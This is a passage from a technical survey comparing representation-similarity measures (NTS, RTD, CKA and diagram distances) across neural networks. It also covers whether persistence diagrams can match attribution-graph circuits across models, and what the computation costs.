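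NTS-M and NTS-E can give different scores even with three inputs. Suppose one model places inputs 1, 2 and 3 on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, and a second model swaps the positions of inputs 1 and 2. In both models, inputs 1 and 2 merge at threshold 1 and input 3 joins them at threshold 2, so NTS-M is 1. But input 3 is closer to input 2 in the first model and to input 1 in the second, so NTS-E is 0.5.

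The table shows each measure for the six sentences, first for two models that both sort by language and then for models A and B. The NTS value depends on how one breaks ties between equal distances. Here, ties go to the pair that comes first in numerical order.

| Measure | Same grouping | Different grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Any diagram distance | 0 | 0 |
| RTD-lite | 0 | 9 |
| SRTD-lite | 0 | 27 |
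| CKA | 1 | 0.12 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.11 |
| NTS (both versions) | 1 | −0.6 |

NTS lies between −1 and 1 and does not change when one model's distances are multiplied by a constant. Two unrelated models tend to score below 0, because a pair of inputs that belongs only to A's tree is close in A but usually not in B, and vice versa. With many inputs, NTS-E for two unrelated models tends towards −0.75 if the edges of each tree are shorter in their own model than all the other selected pairs. NTS also does not measure how distinct the clusters are. Merges at 1, 1.01 and 1.02 count the same as merges at 1, 10 and 100, and tiny changes can reorder a cloud's tree edges when their lengths are nearly equal.

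Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction can measure the chance level for paired measures, which are every row of the table except the first. With only six inputs, however, one shuffle in ten restores the original grouping, so even a perfect score would not be significant at the 5 per cent level.

### How often does the pairing matter?

The six sentences are an extreme case, and ignoring the pairing may do less harm with real data. Tulchinskii and colleagues provide some evidence from an experiment they ran for another purpose. They compressed three data sets to a few dimensions with five methods and compared each compressed cloud with the original. Their quality measures included the Wasserstein distance between the $H_0$ diagrams, which ignores the pairing, and the correlation between the original and compressed distances, which uses it.

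For Fashion MNIST and photographs of objects (COIL-20), compressed to 16 dimensions, distance correlation and the Wasserstein distance between diagrams ranked the five methods in the same order. The third data set was artificial, with points on eleven spheres, one of which enclosed the others. After compression to two dimensions, UMAP had a distance correlation of only 0.02, while an autoencoder trained with RTD reached 0.63. Their Wasserstein distances from the original were 44.9 and 45.3, with errors of about 2 on each, so this score did not separate the best map from one that had preserved almost none of the original distances.

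A compressed cloud is derived from the original, so a method that preserves distances well will usually do well on both measures. When two models are trained separately, neither is derived from the other, so the agreement on the image data may not carry over to them.

### Artificial clusters and small networks

Topological papers often test paired measures by splitting a cloud of 300 points into 2 to 12 clusters, spreading the clusters around a circle of radius 10, and comparing each version with the original cloud. RTD and SRTD rise with the number of clusters and NTS falls, as Wang and Hu think they should, while CKA shows no clear trend. RTD-lite also falls, but because it is a divergence, a lower value means greater similarity. Wang and Hu call this an anomaly and attribute it to the missing comparison with the longer distances.

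Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret the same result differently, arguing that many clusters around a circle start to resemble a single one. This is reasonable, because the distance between neighbouring cluster centres falls from 20 with two clusters to about 5 with twelve. It isn't obvious that one cluster should count as more similar to two clusters than to twelve, so the test is weak evidence for or against any measure.

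Tulchinskii and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and used each measure to find a layer's counterpart in another network. RTD and RTD-lite both succeeded 98 per cent of the time and CKA 96 per cent, so the topological measures had little room to improve on CKA. RTD-lite also gave the lowest values to corresponding layers in four kinds of graph neural network.

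Wang and Hu also trained ten small eight-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared all layers across the 45 pairs, using 5,000 test images. With CKA and NTS, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. With SRTD-lite the pattern was irregular, and the first layer could be closer to the last than a middle layer was. This is compatible with the 98 per cent that Tulchinskii and colleagues reported for finding a layer's counterpart, because that only requires the counterpart to have the lowest score, whatever the order of the other layers.

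NTS and the divergences also showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, which averages each channel over the whole image, while CKA and RSA did not. Wang and Hu interpret this break as a change of function that geometric measures miss. The architecture changes there, but the experiment does not link the break to what the networks can do.

### Seventeen language models

The most relevant test is Wang and Hu's comparison of 17 language models from several families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, InternLM and Baichuan. They gave every model the same 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded the last token's vector at each layer. They repeated some of the analysis on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups.

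The first comparison was between layers within each model. Models from the same family had similar patterns of agreement between layers when measured with NTS, but with CKA only the InternLM family showed this consistently.

The comparisons between models used the sixth layer of each. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs that did not involve a Llama model, which made the families hard to separate. NTS also gave high scores to many unrelated pairs, but the scores were spread over a wider range. The most striking case was a model DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from DeepSeek's larger model R1. Its similarity to the Qwen2.5 family was low under CKA but high under NTS-E.

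Chance could explain part of CKA's saturation. For independent noise with equal variance in every direction, the expected CKA between two layers of width $d$ on $n$ inputs is about $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.80 for a width of 4,096 and 1,000 inputs. For activations with a participation ratio of 20, this chance baseline would be 0.02. Recomputing CKA after shuffling the inputs for one layer would show where the baseline falls between these values.

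The comparison between NTS and CKA may also have been unequal. Wang and Hu standardised each neuron before computing NTS and found that without this step the scores were surprisingly low, especially for the Llama models. If they computed CKA on unstandardised activations, a few neurons with very large values could have dominated its score, and some of the advantage of NTS would come from the standardisation.

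Layer 6 was chosen because it separated the models best. Heat maps are also shown for layers 12 and 18 and the second-to-last layer, but choosing a layer by its results on the same 17 models makes the method look more reliable than it would be on new models. A fair test would fix the layer first and then add model families that played no part in the choice.

The divergences failed on the DeepSeek model. SRTD-lite was 80 between it and its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 47 between InternLM2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are unrelated. The three longest bars in the DeepSeek comparison were 0.602, 0.593 and 0.560, together about 2 per cent of the total. The disagreement must therefore be spread over hundreds of inputs, and discarding the longest bars would not correct the order. Wang and Hu attribute such errors to a few extremely long bars, which fits the results on StereoSet, another collection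 of prompts, where a single bar dominated the total, but not the DeepSeek comparison.

The individual bars are still informative, because each one belongs to a pair of inputs. The longest bar in the DeepSeek comparison came from two questions with the same answer, one about which relatives a person may not marry in Canada and the other about the same rule in Britain. Ordinary persistence diagrams don't link how the two models treat particular inputs in this way.

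A score can also recognise a model's parent without recognising a shared mechanism. A model that starts from another's weights may keep the same arrangement of inputs in an early layer while its later layers learn a new way to produce the answer. Two models without a common ancestor may also have learned the same procedure. Lineage is convenient for testing a score because the right answer is known, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's would usually reveal a fine-tuned copy more directly.

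### Independent benchmarks

Barannikov and colleagues reported that RTD correlates with how often two networks disagree in their predictions. Ballester and colleagues thought this link needed more experiments, and *ReSi* has since provided some.

*ReSi* compares 24 similarity measures on six tests. Two check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in outputs between networks that differ only in their random seed. Three check whether it separates networks whose training differed in the degree of random labeling, in misleading shortcuts in the data, or in data augmentation (random changes to the training inputs). The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

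The benchmark includes RTD but not RTD-lite, SRTD, NTS or any distance between persistence diagrams. It also includes IMD, which is the nearest substitute for a diagram distance because it compares the overall shapes of two point clouds and needs no pairing between their points. The table shows the published results for one language model and one vision model. The first two rows and the last row give rank correlations, and the other rows show how well a score separates the groups, with 1 for perfect separation.

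| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: RTD | BERT: IMD | ResNet-18: CKA | ResNet-18: RTD | ResNet-18: IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
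| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

RTD correlates positively with differences in output in BERT, but the correlation is slightly negative in ResNet-18. It is also negative, at −0.14, in the graph network for which the benchmark gives the same details. CKA has a significant positive correlation with output differences in all three.

RTD beats IMD in 11 of the 18 comparisons across these three networks, ties in one and loses in six. The largest difference is in the order of ResNet-18's layers, which RTD recovers almost perfectly and IMD not at all. This suggests that the pairing helps, though the two measures differ in other ways.

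Across all its models and data sets, *ReSi* finds that the topological measures do worse than measures based on aligning the representations, on tables of similarities between inputs, or on nearest neighbours. Unpaired descriptive statistics, such as the difference in average vector length, also do badly. No measure is best everywhere. CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours is the best overall choice for vision. For language models, *ReSi* recommends CKA or distance correlation, which compares tables of distances.

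### When the models cannot take the same inputs

An unpaired score is sometimes the only choice. One model may read protein sequences and the other English text, or a hospital may release its model's activations but not the patient records that produced them. Generated images can't be paired with real ones either, because a generated image doesn't correspond to any particular real image. Geometry Score, an earlier topological measure, compares the two collections of images by their loops, regardless of where the loops lie.

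Some pairing is often possible even when two models' inputs seem unpaired. For example, a vision model can process photographs while a language model processes their captions, with each photograph paired to its caption. If two collections of inputs share only categories, such as 100 kinds of animal, one can average each model's activations within each category and apply a paired measure to the two sets of 100 averages.

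Shared categories can also improve a diagram distance if one computes and compares the two models' diagrams separately for each category or combination of categories. In the six-sentence example, the English sentences alone have finite $H_0$ bars of lengths 1 and 1 in model A, but 1 and 10 in model B. The bottleneck distance is 5 for these three sentences, whereas it was 0 for all six.

Neuron graphs are harder to compare with a paired measure because one would first have to work out which neurons in the two networks match. Tulchinskii and colleagues' RTD-lite, for example, can compare any two weighted graphs whose vertices correspond one to one.

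## Can diagram distances match circuit graphs across models?

No published study appears to have computed a bottleneck or Wasserstein distance between attribution graphs, either within one model or across models. The closest work uses other graphs or other summaries. *HalluZig* (2026) computes persistence diagrams from a language model's attention patterns to detect hallucinations. *CodeCircuit* (2026) reduces pruned attribution graphs to a fixed list of statistics to judge whether generated code is correct, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of such graphs to check reasoning steps. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* maps how a model's features cluster but does not measure distances between diagrams.

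Diagram distances will probably do badly at matching circuit graphs across models, because a diagram omits information that determines what a circuit does, and the graph itself depends on choices unrelated to the model.

### From transcoder features to a graph

Most layers of a language model contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. A transcoder is a wider network that imitates an MLP block while using only a few of its units at a time. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for every MLP block of Google's Gemma 3 4B. For a block's input $x$, the transcoder computes

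$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $y$ approximates the block's output. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and Yang and colleagues keep only the 48 largest.

The next step is to fix a prompt and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. With the set of active features fixed too, the rest of the computation is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each active feature adds to the input of each later one. As in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, this amount is the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$ of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$. The effective weight is

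$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where $d_s$ is the vector that $s$ adds to the model's internal state, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ responds to, and $J$ describes how the frozen layers between them transform the signal. Researchers call $w_{s \to t}$ a virtual weight, because no single parameter of the model holds it. Activations are never negative, so the virtual weight determines the sign: a positive edge promotes its target and a negative one suppresses it. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the ReLU, apart from a constant.

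Tokens and candidate outputs are also vertices, and error vertices represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce. All edges run from earlier to later in the computation, so the graph has no directed cycles.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, give typical graph sizes for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. A graph that explains one image feature starts with about 10,000 vertices, because each feature has a separate vertex at each position in the image. Merging the positions leaves 900 to 1,000 vertices and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. They then rank the vertices by influence, the summed strength of all paths to the target, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80 per cent of it, along with all error vertices. They also keep the edges that cover 98 per cent of the remaining influence. Pruning reduces the vertices by a factor of about 2.4 and the edges by a factor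 of about 10, which leaves roughly 400 vertices and 27,000 to 41,000 edges.

Other studies prune differently. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect and the edges that account for 95 per cent. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4 for different experiments on the same model. Some studies also limit the number of features before pruning, to 7,500 in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and 4,096 in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*.

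### What each way of making a diagram discards

The obvious filtration ignores the signs of the edge weights and adds edges from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, as researchers did with weight graphs. One must also choose which triangles and larger simplices to fill in. Unlike the weight graph of a multilayer perceptron, an attribution graph has triangles, because one feature can affect another both directly and through a third.

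For an attribution graph, the directed flag complex and the undirected clique complex have the same persistence diagram. The clique complex ignores edge direction and has a simplex for every set of vertices that all have edges between them. The directed flag complex has a simplex for every sequence of vertices in which each vertex has an edge to every later one. Because attribution graphs have no directed cycles, any set of mutually connected vertices has exactly one such order, so the two complexes contain the same simplices. Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues (2019), in *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks*, proved the corresponding result for multilayer perceptrons.

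Path homology is more sensitive to edge direction than the directed flag complex because it builds its complexes from directed paths instead of simplices. *Persistent Path Homology of Directed Networks* (Chowdhury and Mémoli, 2017) turned it into a persistent method. Suppose one graph has edges from $a$ and $c$ to both $b$ and $d$, and another has two routes from $w$ to $y$, one through $x$ and one through $z$. Both graphs are squares if we ignore the arrows, and the directed flag complex finds one loop in each. Path homology finds a loop only in the first graph, because the two routes in the second share a start and an end, and their difference fills the square. This distinction is useful for circuits, since the second pattern is a pair of parallel routes to one result.

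However, Chowdhury and Mémoli also proved that reversing every edge leaves the diagrams unchanged, so a diagram does not show which end of the circuit is the input. Their method assumes non-negative weights, so the signs are still lost. Depth causes trouble too. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that a fully connected network with $L$ layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$ has path homology only in dimension $L-1$ (leaving aside its single connected component), with

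$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} (n_i - 1)$$

independent holes. Three layers of ten neurons have 729 holes in dimension 2, and four such layers have 6,561 in dimension 3. The holes of the two networks are in different diagrams, so there is nothing to match. The theorem does not cover attribution graphs, whose edges can skip layers, but it is a warning against assuming that path homology is independent of architecture.

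Edge weights also need to be normalised before models can be compared. A transcoder feature, like a ReLU neuron, can be rescaled without changing the output, but scaling up its encoder weights tenfold makes every edge into it ten times as heavy. Mazur and colleagues fix the length of every decoder vector at 1, which removes this ambiguity within one model, but two models can still differ in the size of their internal states. Dividing each edge by the total absolute weight entering its target removes this difference, but then a feature's only incoming edge always has weight 1, however weak it was.

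Pruning a vertex removes a bar from the $H_0$ diagram. Pruning an edge can remove the triangles that would have filled a loop, so the loop never dies and the distance can become infinite unless one caps the bars.

### When a feature promotes in one model and suppresses in another

Three hypothetical models each have one token, one feature and one output. The feature promotes the output in model A and suppresses it in model B. Model C has the same total as B, but the feature and the token have swapped roles.

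| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token → feature | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature → output | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Token → output | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total input to the output | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Let all vertices enter at 0 and an edge of weight $w$ enter at $1/|w|$. In model A, the token and the feature join at 0.25, and the output joins them at 0.5. The $H_0$ diagram is therefore (0, 0.25), (0, 0.5) and (0, ∞). The last edge enters at 1 and would close a loop, but the triangle that fills it enters at the same moment, so there are no loops. Models B and C have the same diagrams, so every distance between the three models is 0. Path homology gives the same result.

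Using signed weights helps a little, because it distinguishes model A from model B. If all vertices are present from the start and an edge of weight $w$ enters at $-w$, the two finite bars end at −4 and −2 in A but at −4 and −1 in B, so the bottleneck distance between them is 1. But model C's bars also end at −4 and −1, so B and C still look identical, although the feature suppresses the output in one and promotes it in the other. Using separate diagrams for positive and negative edges does not distinguish B from C either.

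Opposite effects are common in real circuits. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about state capitals, and often found features with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. When they grouped features with standard clustering methods, 10 to 23 per cent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects. They had to design their similarity measure to separate such features.

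Larger graphs give even more ways for different graphs to share a diagram by coincidence. In *Exact Topological Compliance*, Ji, Roy and Garg (2026) generate different graphs with exactly the same diagram on demand, using a filtration that adds vertices in order of their number of edges. Simpler statistics have the same weakness. In *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used five graph statistics, such as clustering and average path length, to compare 62,480 attention heads from 151 transformer models with seven human brain networks. They warn that two networks can have identical values "while performing completely different computations". Fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour considerably, hardly affected their scores.

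### One mechanism, many circuits

The opposite error is also possible, where two graphs look different although the mechanism is the same. The best evidence comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), in which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C again, the model has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to very common words, plus a control mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted a circuit three times in each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, which gave 75 circuits. The vertices are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the algorithm removes every edge whose removal barely changes the output.

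The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The last column shows how well a circuit does on the data of another extraction from the same band, relative to its own data.

| Model | Edges in the full graph | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
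| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same band, yet the circuits were interchangeable. Using different bands changed little further. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the internal state for a sequence from one band with the state for a sequence from another. In all but the smallest model, the prediction followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time.

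A diagram distance might do better here than edge overlap, because it doesn't depend on which edge is which, and two substitute routes could have much the same shape. Nobody has tested this. But the circuits also differed in size. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for the rarest of the four bands of words kept about 2,600 edges (3.2 per cent of the total), and those for the most common words kept about 2,000 (2.5 per cent). Moving the pruning threshold one step changed the size by a factor of two to three. The number of edges limits how many loops a graph can have, so the $H_1$ diagrams would probably change a good deal while the mechanism stayed the same.

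A distance between two models therefore means little without the distance between repeated extractions from each model. Even with that baseline, pooling models of different sizes can mislead. Across all five Pythia models, a circuit's size as a share of the full graph correlated at 0.96 with the share of its edges common to all conditions. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01.

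Combining several extractions makes the circuits more stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B the average overlap between these edge sets was 0.656, and in all but the smallest model the sets recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy. Such a consensus circuit is probably a better starting point for comparing diagrams than a single extraction.

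Different circuits can also indicate different mechanisms. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The same method then found circuits that differed in both structure and function, so interpreting the size of a structural difference also requires a functional test.

Attribution graphs may vary more or less than these circuits, since their vertices are features and each graph describes a single prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that the attribution graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, two closely related concepts, shared few features even on the same prompt. But the two concepts may depend on different mechanisms, so this result does not show how much the graph of a single mechanism varies.

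### The vertices depend on the dictionary

A model's list of features depends on the transcoder researchers train to produce it, and a larger transcoder may split one feature into several. Suppose a second transcoder for model A splits the feature into two halves that are active together. An edge of weight 2 runs from the token to each half, and an edge of weight 1 runs from each half to the output. The finite $H_0$ bars now end at 0.5, 0.5 and 1, instead of 0.25 and 0.5. The bottleneck distance between the two diagrams of model A is 0.5, the largest possible for bars of these lengths, whereas the distance between A and B was 0.

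*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows such splits in Gemma 3 4B, where some single neurons correspond to several transcoder features. It also argues that many transcoder features are really neurons.

If so, one could use the neurons instead of the dictionary. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for this in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but Cammarata believes they misread the early evidence. A neuron's activation has a positive and a negative side, each called a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one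 job.

Arora and colleagues build their attribution graphs from neurons. Because neurons are part of the model, two researchers who use the same settings get the same graph. This does not make the graphs of different models comparable, because one neuron in a narrow model can split into several in a wider one, just as features split between a small dictionary and a large one. In Cammarata's vision models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

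### Finding the corresponding parts

Comparing circuits across models properly requires knowing which parts of one model correspond to which parts of the other. This is easy when one model is a retrained version of the other. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses identical prompts to compare the 1,000 most important edges before and after retraining.

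For unrelated models, one can run both on the same inputs and pair the features whose activations correlate most, which uses the same information as a paired measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) does something similar within one model, matching the graphs for an ordinary prompt and its attacked version by position in the architecture and similarity of activations. It matches every vertex to the most similar one, even when a feature has no real counterpart. Matching across models would require a minimum similarity, below which a feature stays unmatched.

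Features that are active on the same inputs can still have opposite effects, as in models A and B. To distinguish them, it would help to use the profiles that Arora and colleagues compute for each feature, which record how much each input token contributed to the feature and how much the feature contributed to each candidate output. Two models with the same vocabulary share those tokens and outputs, so their profiles should be comparable, although Arora and colleagues used them only within single models. Similar profiles would also identify the two halves of a split feature. Adding the halves' edge weights restores the original weights of 4 and 2.

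Graph matching instead uses the edges, looking for the assignment of vertices that makes the weights of the two graphs agree best. For directed graphs of different sizes, Chowdhury and Mémoli use a version of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance with edge weights in place of distances between points. They define it for non-negative weights, but the formula also works with negative ones. If the token, feature and output in model A are each matched to their counterparts in model B, the largest difference in weight is 4, on the edge from the feature to the output. The best correspondence is hard to find. Two graphs of 400 vertices have about $10^{869}$ one-to-one assignments, and although shared tokens and outputs rule out most of them, similar parts of a graph can still be exchanged by mistake.

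One can test a proposed match directly by switching off the matched features in each model and comparing how the outputs change. This works even for models of different widths, where activations cannot simply be copied from one to another. Switching the feature off lowers the output from 3 to 1 in model A, raises it from −1 to 1 in model B and lowers it from −1 to −2 in model C, so this intervention distinguishes three models whose absolute-weight diagrams were identical.

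Mazur and colleagues provide some evidence that causal information is worth the effort. They tried to correct cases where the image generator gave an object its usual colour instead of the one in the prompt. Adjusting features chosen from the attribution graph destroyed the object less often than adjusting the same number of features chosen because they were active together. Once a match between two models has passed such tests, one can compare the signed, directed edges directly and no longer needs the diagrams.

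## How much does the score cost to compute?

For a point cloud of 1,000 inputs, a distance based on connected components takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer once the activations are available. Adding loops takes seconds, and adding hollow spaces ($H_2$) probably a minute or more. Weight graphs require far more computation because they grow with the network.

Computing the score has four stages: running the inputs through both models, measuring the distances between activation vectors, computing a diagram for each model, and matching the two diagrams.

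### Activations and distances

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 16 seconds on a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. One run gives the activations of every layer. For these prompts, the last-token vectors from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B take up about half a gigabyte.

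Computing the pairwise distances between $n$ inputs takes about $n^2 d$ steps, where $d$ is the number of neurons. For 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, this means 499,500 distances and about 2 billion subtractions, but the finished table takes up only 2 MB. The later stages use only this table, so the computation they need doesn't depend directly on the number of neurons.

### From distances to a diagram

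The $H_0$ diagram requires only a minimum spanning tree, which takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ inputs, or slightly more if the edges are sorted first. The tree for 1,000 inputs has 999 edges. Loops are harder to compute because this also requires finding when triangles fill them in, and hollow spaces require tetrahedra.

| Homology | What ends a feature | Growth | Number for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
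| $H_0$ | Edges | $n^2$ | 499,500, of which 999 matter |
| $H_1$ | Triangles | $n^3$ | 166,167,000 |
| $H_2$ | Tetrahedra | $n^4$ | 41,417,124,750 |

The standard algorithm for $H_1$ makes a large table with one column per triangle, listing the triangle's three edges. It goes through the triangles in the order they enter the filtration and adds earlier columns to later ones, cancelling edges that occur twice, until no two columns have the same last edge. If a column still contains edges, the last one created a loop that the column's triangle filled.

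At 8 bytes per entry, the table for $H_1$ takes up 4 GB and the one for $H_2$ 1.3 TB. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of simplices. For $H_1$ on $n$ inputs, that is growth of $n^9$, so doubling the inputs could multiply the time by 512, though real data rarely come near this limit.

### How Ripser avoids most of the work

*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes the shortcuts that make Bauer's program fast. The program first transposes the table, so that each column represents an edge and lists the triangles containing it. This leaves the diagram unchanged but reduces the number of columns needed to compute $H_1$ for 1,000 inputs from 166 million to 499,500. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) uses the same arrangement to save memory on graphics cards.

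Ripser also skips columns whose results it already has. The 999 edges of the spanning tree join components, so they can't create loops, and skipping their columns leaves 498,501. Neither step is enough alone. In Bauer's example of 192 points and homology up to $H_2$, the standard method processes 56 million columns. Skipping columns alone lowers this only to 55 million, but the two steps together lower it to 1.2 million.

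Ripser doesn't store the table either. It uses a formula to number every triangle (the triangle on points 5, 3 and 0 is number 13, for example) and computes a column's contents from the distances whenever it needs them. Bauer found that this saved time as well as memory, because processors calculate faster than they fetch data.

Most of the remaining columns need no additions. When an edge is the last side of a triangle to enter the filtration, and that triangle is the first to contain the edge, Ripser can pair the two immediately. In $H_1$, every loop that is born and dies at the same threshold corresponds to such a pair. In a cloud of 2,000 points, Ripser found all but 576 of about 1.4 million pairs this way.

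Bauer measured these times on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. Eirene was the fastest of the other programs in these three tests.

| Points | Homology up to | Ripser | Eirene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $H_1$ | 2.4 s, 97 MB | 95 s, 8.0 GB |
| 192 | $H_2$ | 0.66 s, 116 MB | 11.7 s, 1.6 GB |
| 512 | $H_2$ | 5.5 s, 518 MB | 33 s, 5.6 GB |

An $H_1$ diagram for 1,000 inputs should therefore take about a second. If the time for $H_2$ is proportional to the number of tetrahedra, it would rise from 5.5 seconds for 512 points to about 80 seconds for 1,000.

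These estimates may be optimistic for neural networks. Songdechakraiwut and Wu found that methods based on Vietoris–Rips diagrams could handle dense graphs of only a few hundred vertices on a laptop. They used simulated networks with built-in modules, and their times included comparing the diagrams, so their results are not directly comparable with the estimates above. But the running time depends on the data, so it helps to time a few real layers before planning a large experiment.

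### Matching the diagrams

Computing an exact Wasserstein distance means solving an assignment problem. The classic Hungarian algorithm does this in time proportional to $N^3$, where $N$ is the total number of points in both diagrams (*Approximation algorithms for 1-Wasserstein distance between persistence diagrams*, 2021). For two $H_0$ diagrams with 999 finite bars each, that is about 8 billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. The $H_1$ diagrams are probably of similar size, judging by the Gaussian cloud that Malhotra and colleagues used as a control, which had about 1.5 loops per input.

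Kerber, Morozov and Nigmetov (2016), in *Geometry Helps to Compare Persistence Diagrams*, made both distances much faster to compute by using the fact that the points lie in a plane. For the bottleneck distance, their program picks a length $r$ and checks whether a complete matching exists in which no point moves further than $r$. It then raises or lowers $r$ and tries again. A search tree lets it ignore points too far away to be partners. In theory, using the geometry reduces the time from $N^{2.5}$ to $N^{1.5}\log N$. In their tests, the time grew as $N^{1.4}$ with the search tree and $N^{2.3}$ without it.

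The Wasserstein distance can be approximated with an auction algorithm. The points of one diagram bid for partners in the other, and each bid raises the price of the chosen partner by at least a small amount $\varepsilon$. The resulting matching costs at most $n\varepsilon$ more than the best one, where $n$ is the number of bidders. The algorithm repeats the auction with smaller values of $\varepsilon$ until the distance is guaranteed to be within 1 per cent of the true value. The measured running time grew as $N^{1.6}$. On realistic diagrams the auction was 50 to 400 times as fast as an existing program, although that program computed the exact distance. An error of 1 per cent hardly matters for telling different models apart, but it could change the order of two nearly equal scores.

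The sliced Wasserstein distance is fast because it needs only sorting. With $M$ directions, it takes time proportional to $MN\log N$, according to Carrière and colleagues. Computing it exactly, over all directions, takes about $N^2\log N$ (*Scalar Field Comparison with Topological Descriptors*, 2021). However, it is a different distance and has only the weak guarantees described earlier.

### When sorting gives the exact distance

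All $H_0$ bars of a point cloud start at 0, so each diagram is a list of lengths. If both lists have $N$ entries, sorting them and pairing the entries in order takes $N\log N$ steps. The result is the exact Wasserstein distance only if no matching that uses the diagonal gives a smaller value.

Suppose one diagram has finite bars of lengths 1 and 3, and the other has bars of lengths 3 and 9. Then $W_1$ is 0.5 + 0 + 4.5 = 5, which comes from matching the two bars of length 3 and sending the others to the diagonal. Pairing the bars in sorted order, 1 with 3 and 3 with 9, gives a larger total of 2 + 6 = 8.

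Sorting gives the exact $W_1$ whenever the longest finite bar across the two diagrams is at most three times as long as the shortest. Matching two bars of lengths $a$ and $b$ adds $|a-b|$ to the total, while leaving both unmatched adds $(a+b)/2$, so matching is never worse if neither bar is more than three times as long as the other. For the bottleneck distance, the limit is a factor of two. Models with very different activation scales easily exceed these limits, as do point clouds with a few near-duplicate inputs.

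Janthial and Lacombe (2026), in *Revisiting the Sliced Wasserstein Kernel for Persistence Diagrams*, warn against confusing the distance between persistence diagrams with the ordinary Wasserstein distance between probability distributions. The ordinary distance requires moving everything in one distribution to the other, while the diagram distance allows sending any amount to the diagonal. A standard software function for the ordinary distance can therefore return the wrong value for persistence diagrams.

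The exact distance still takes little compute for $H_0$. An algorithm can go through the two sorted lists and, at each step, either match the next two bars or send one of them to the diagonal. Keeping the smallest total for every pair of positions takes about a million steps for two lists of 999 bars.

### Diagrams with a million bars

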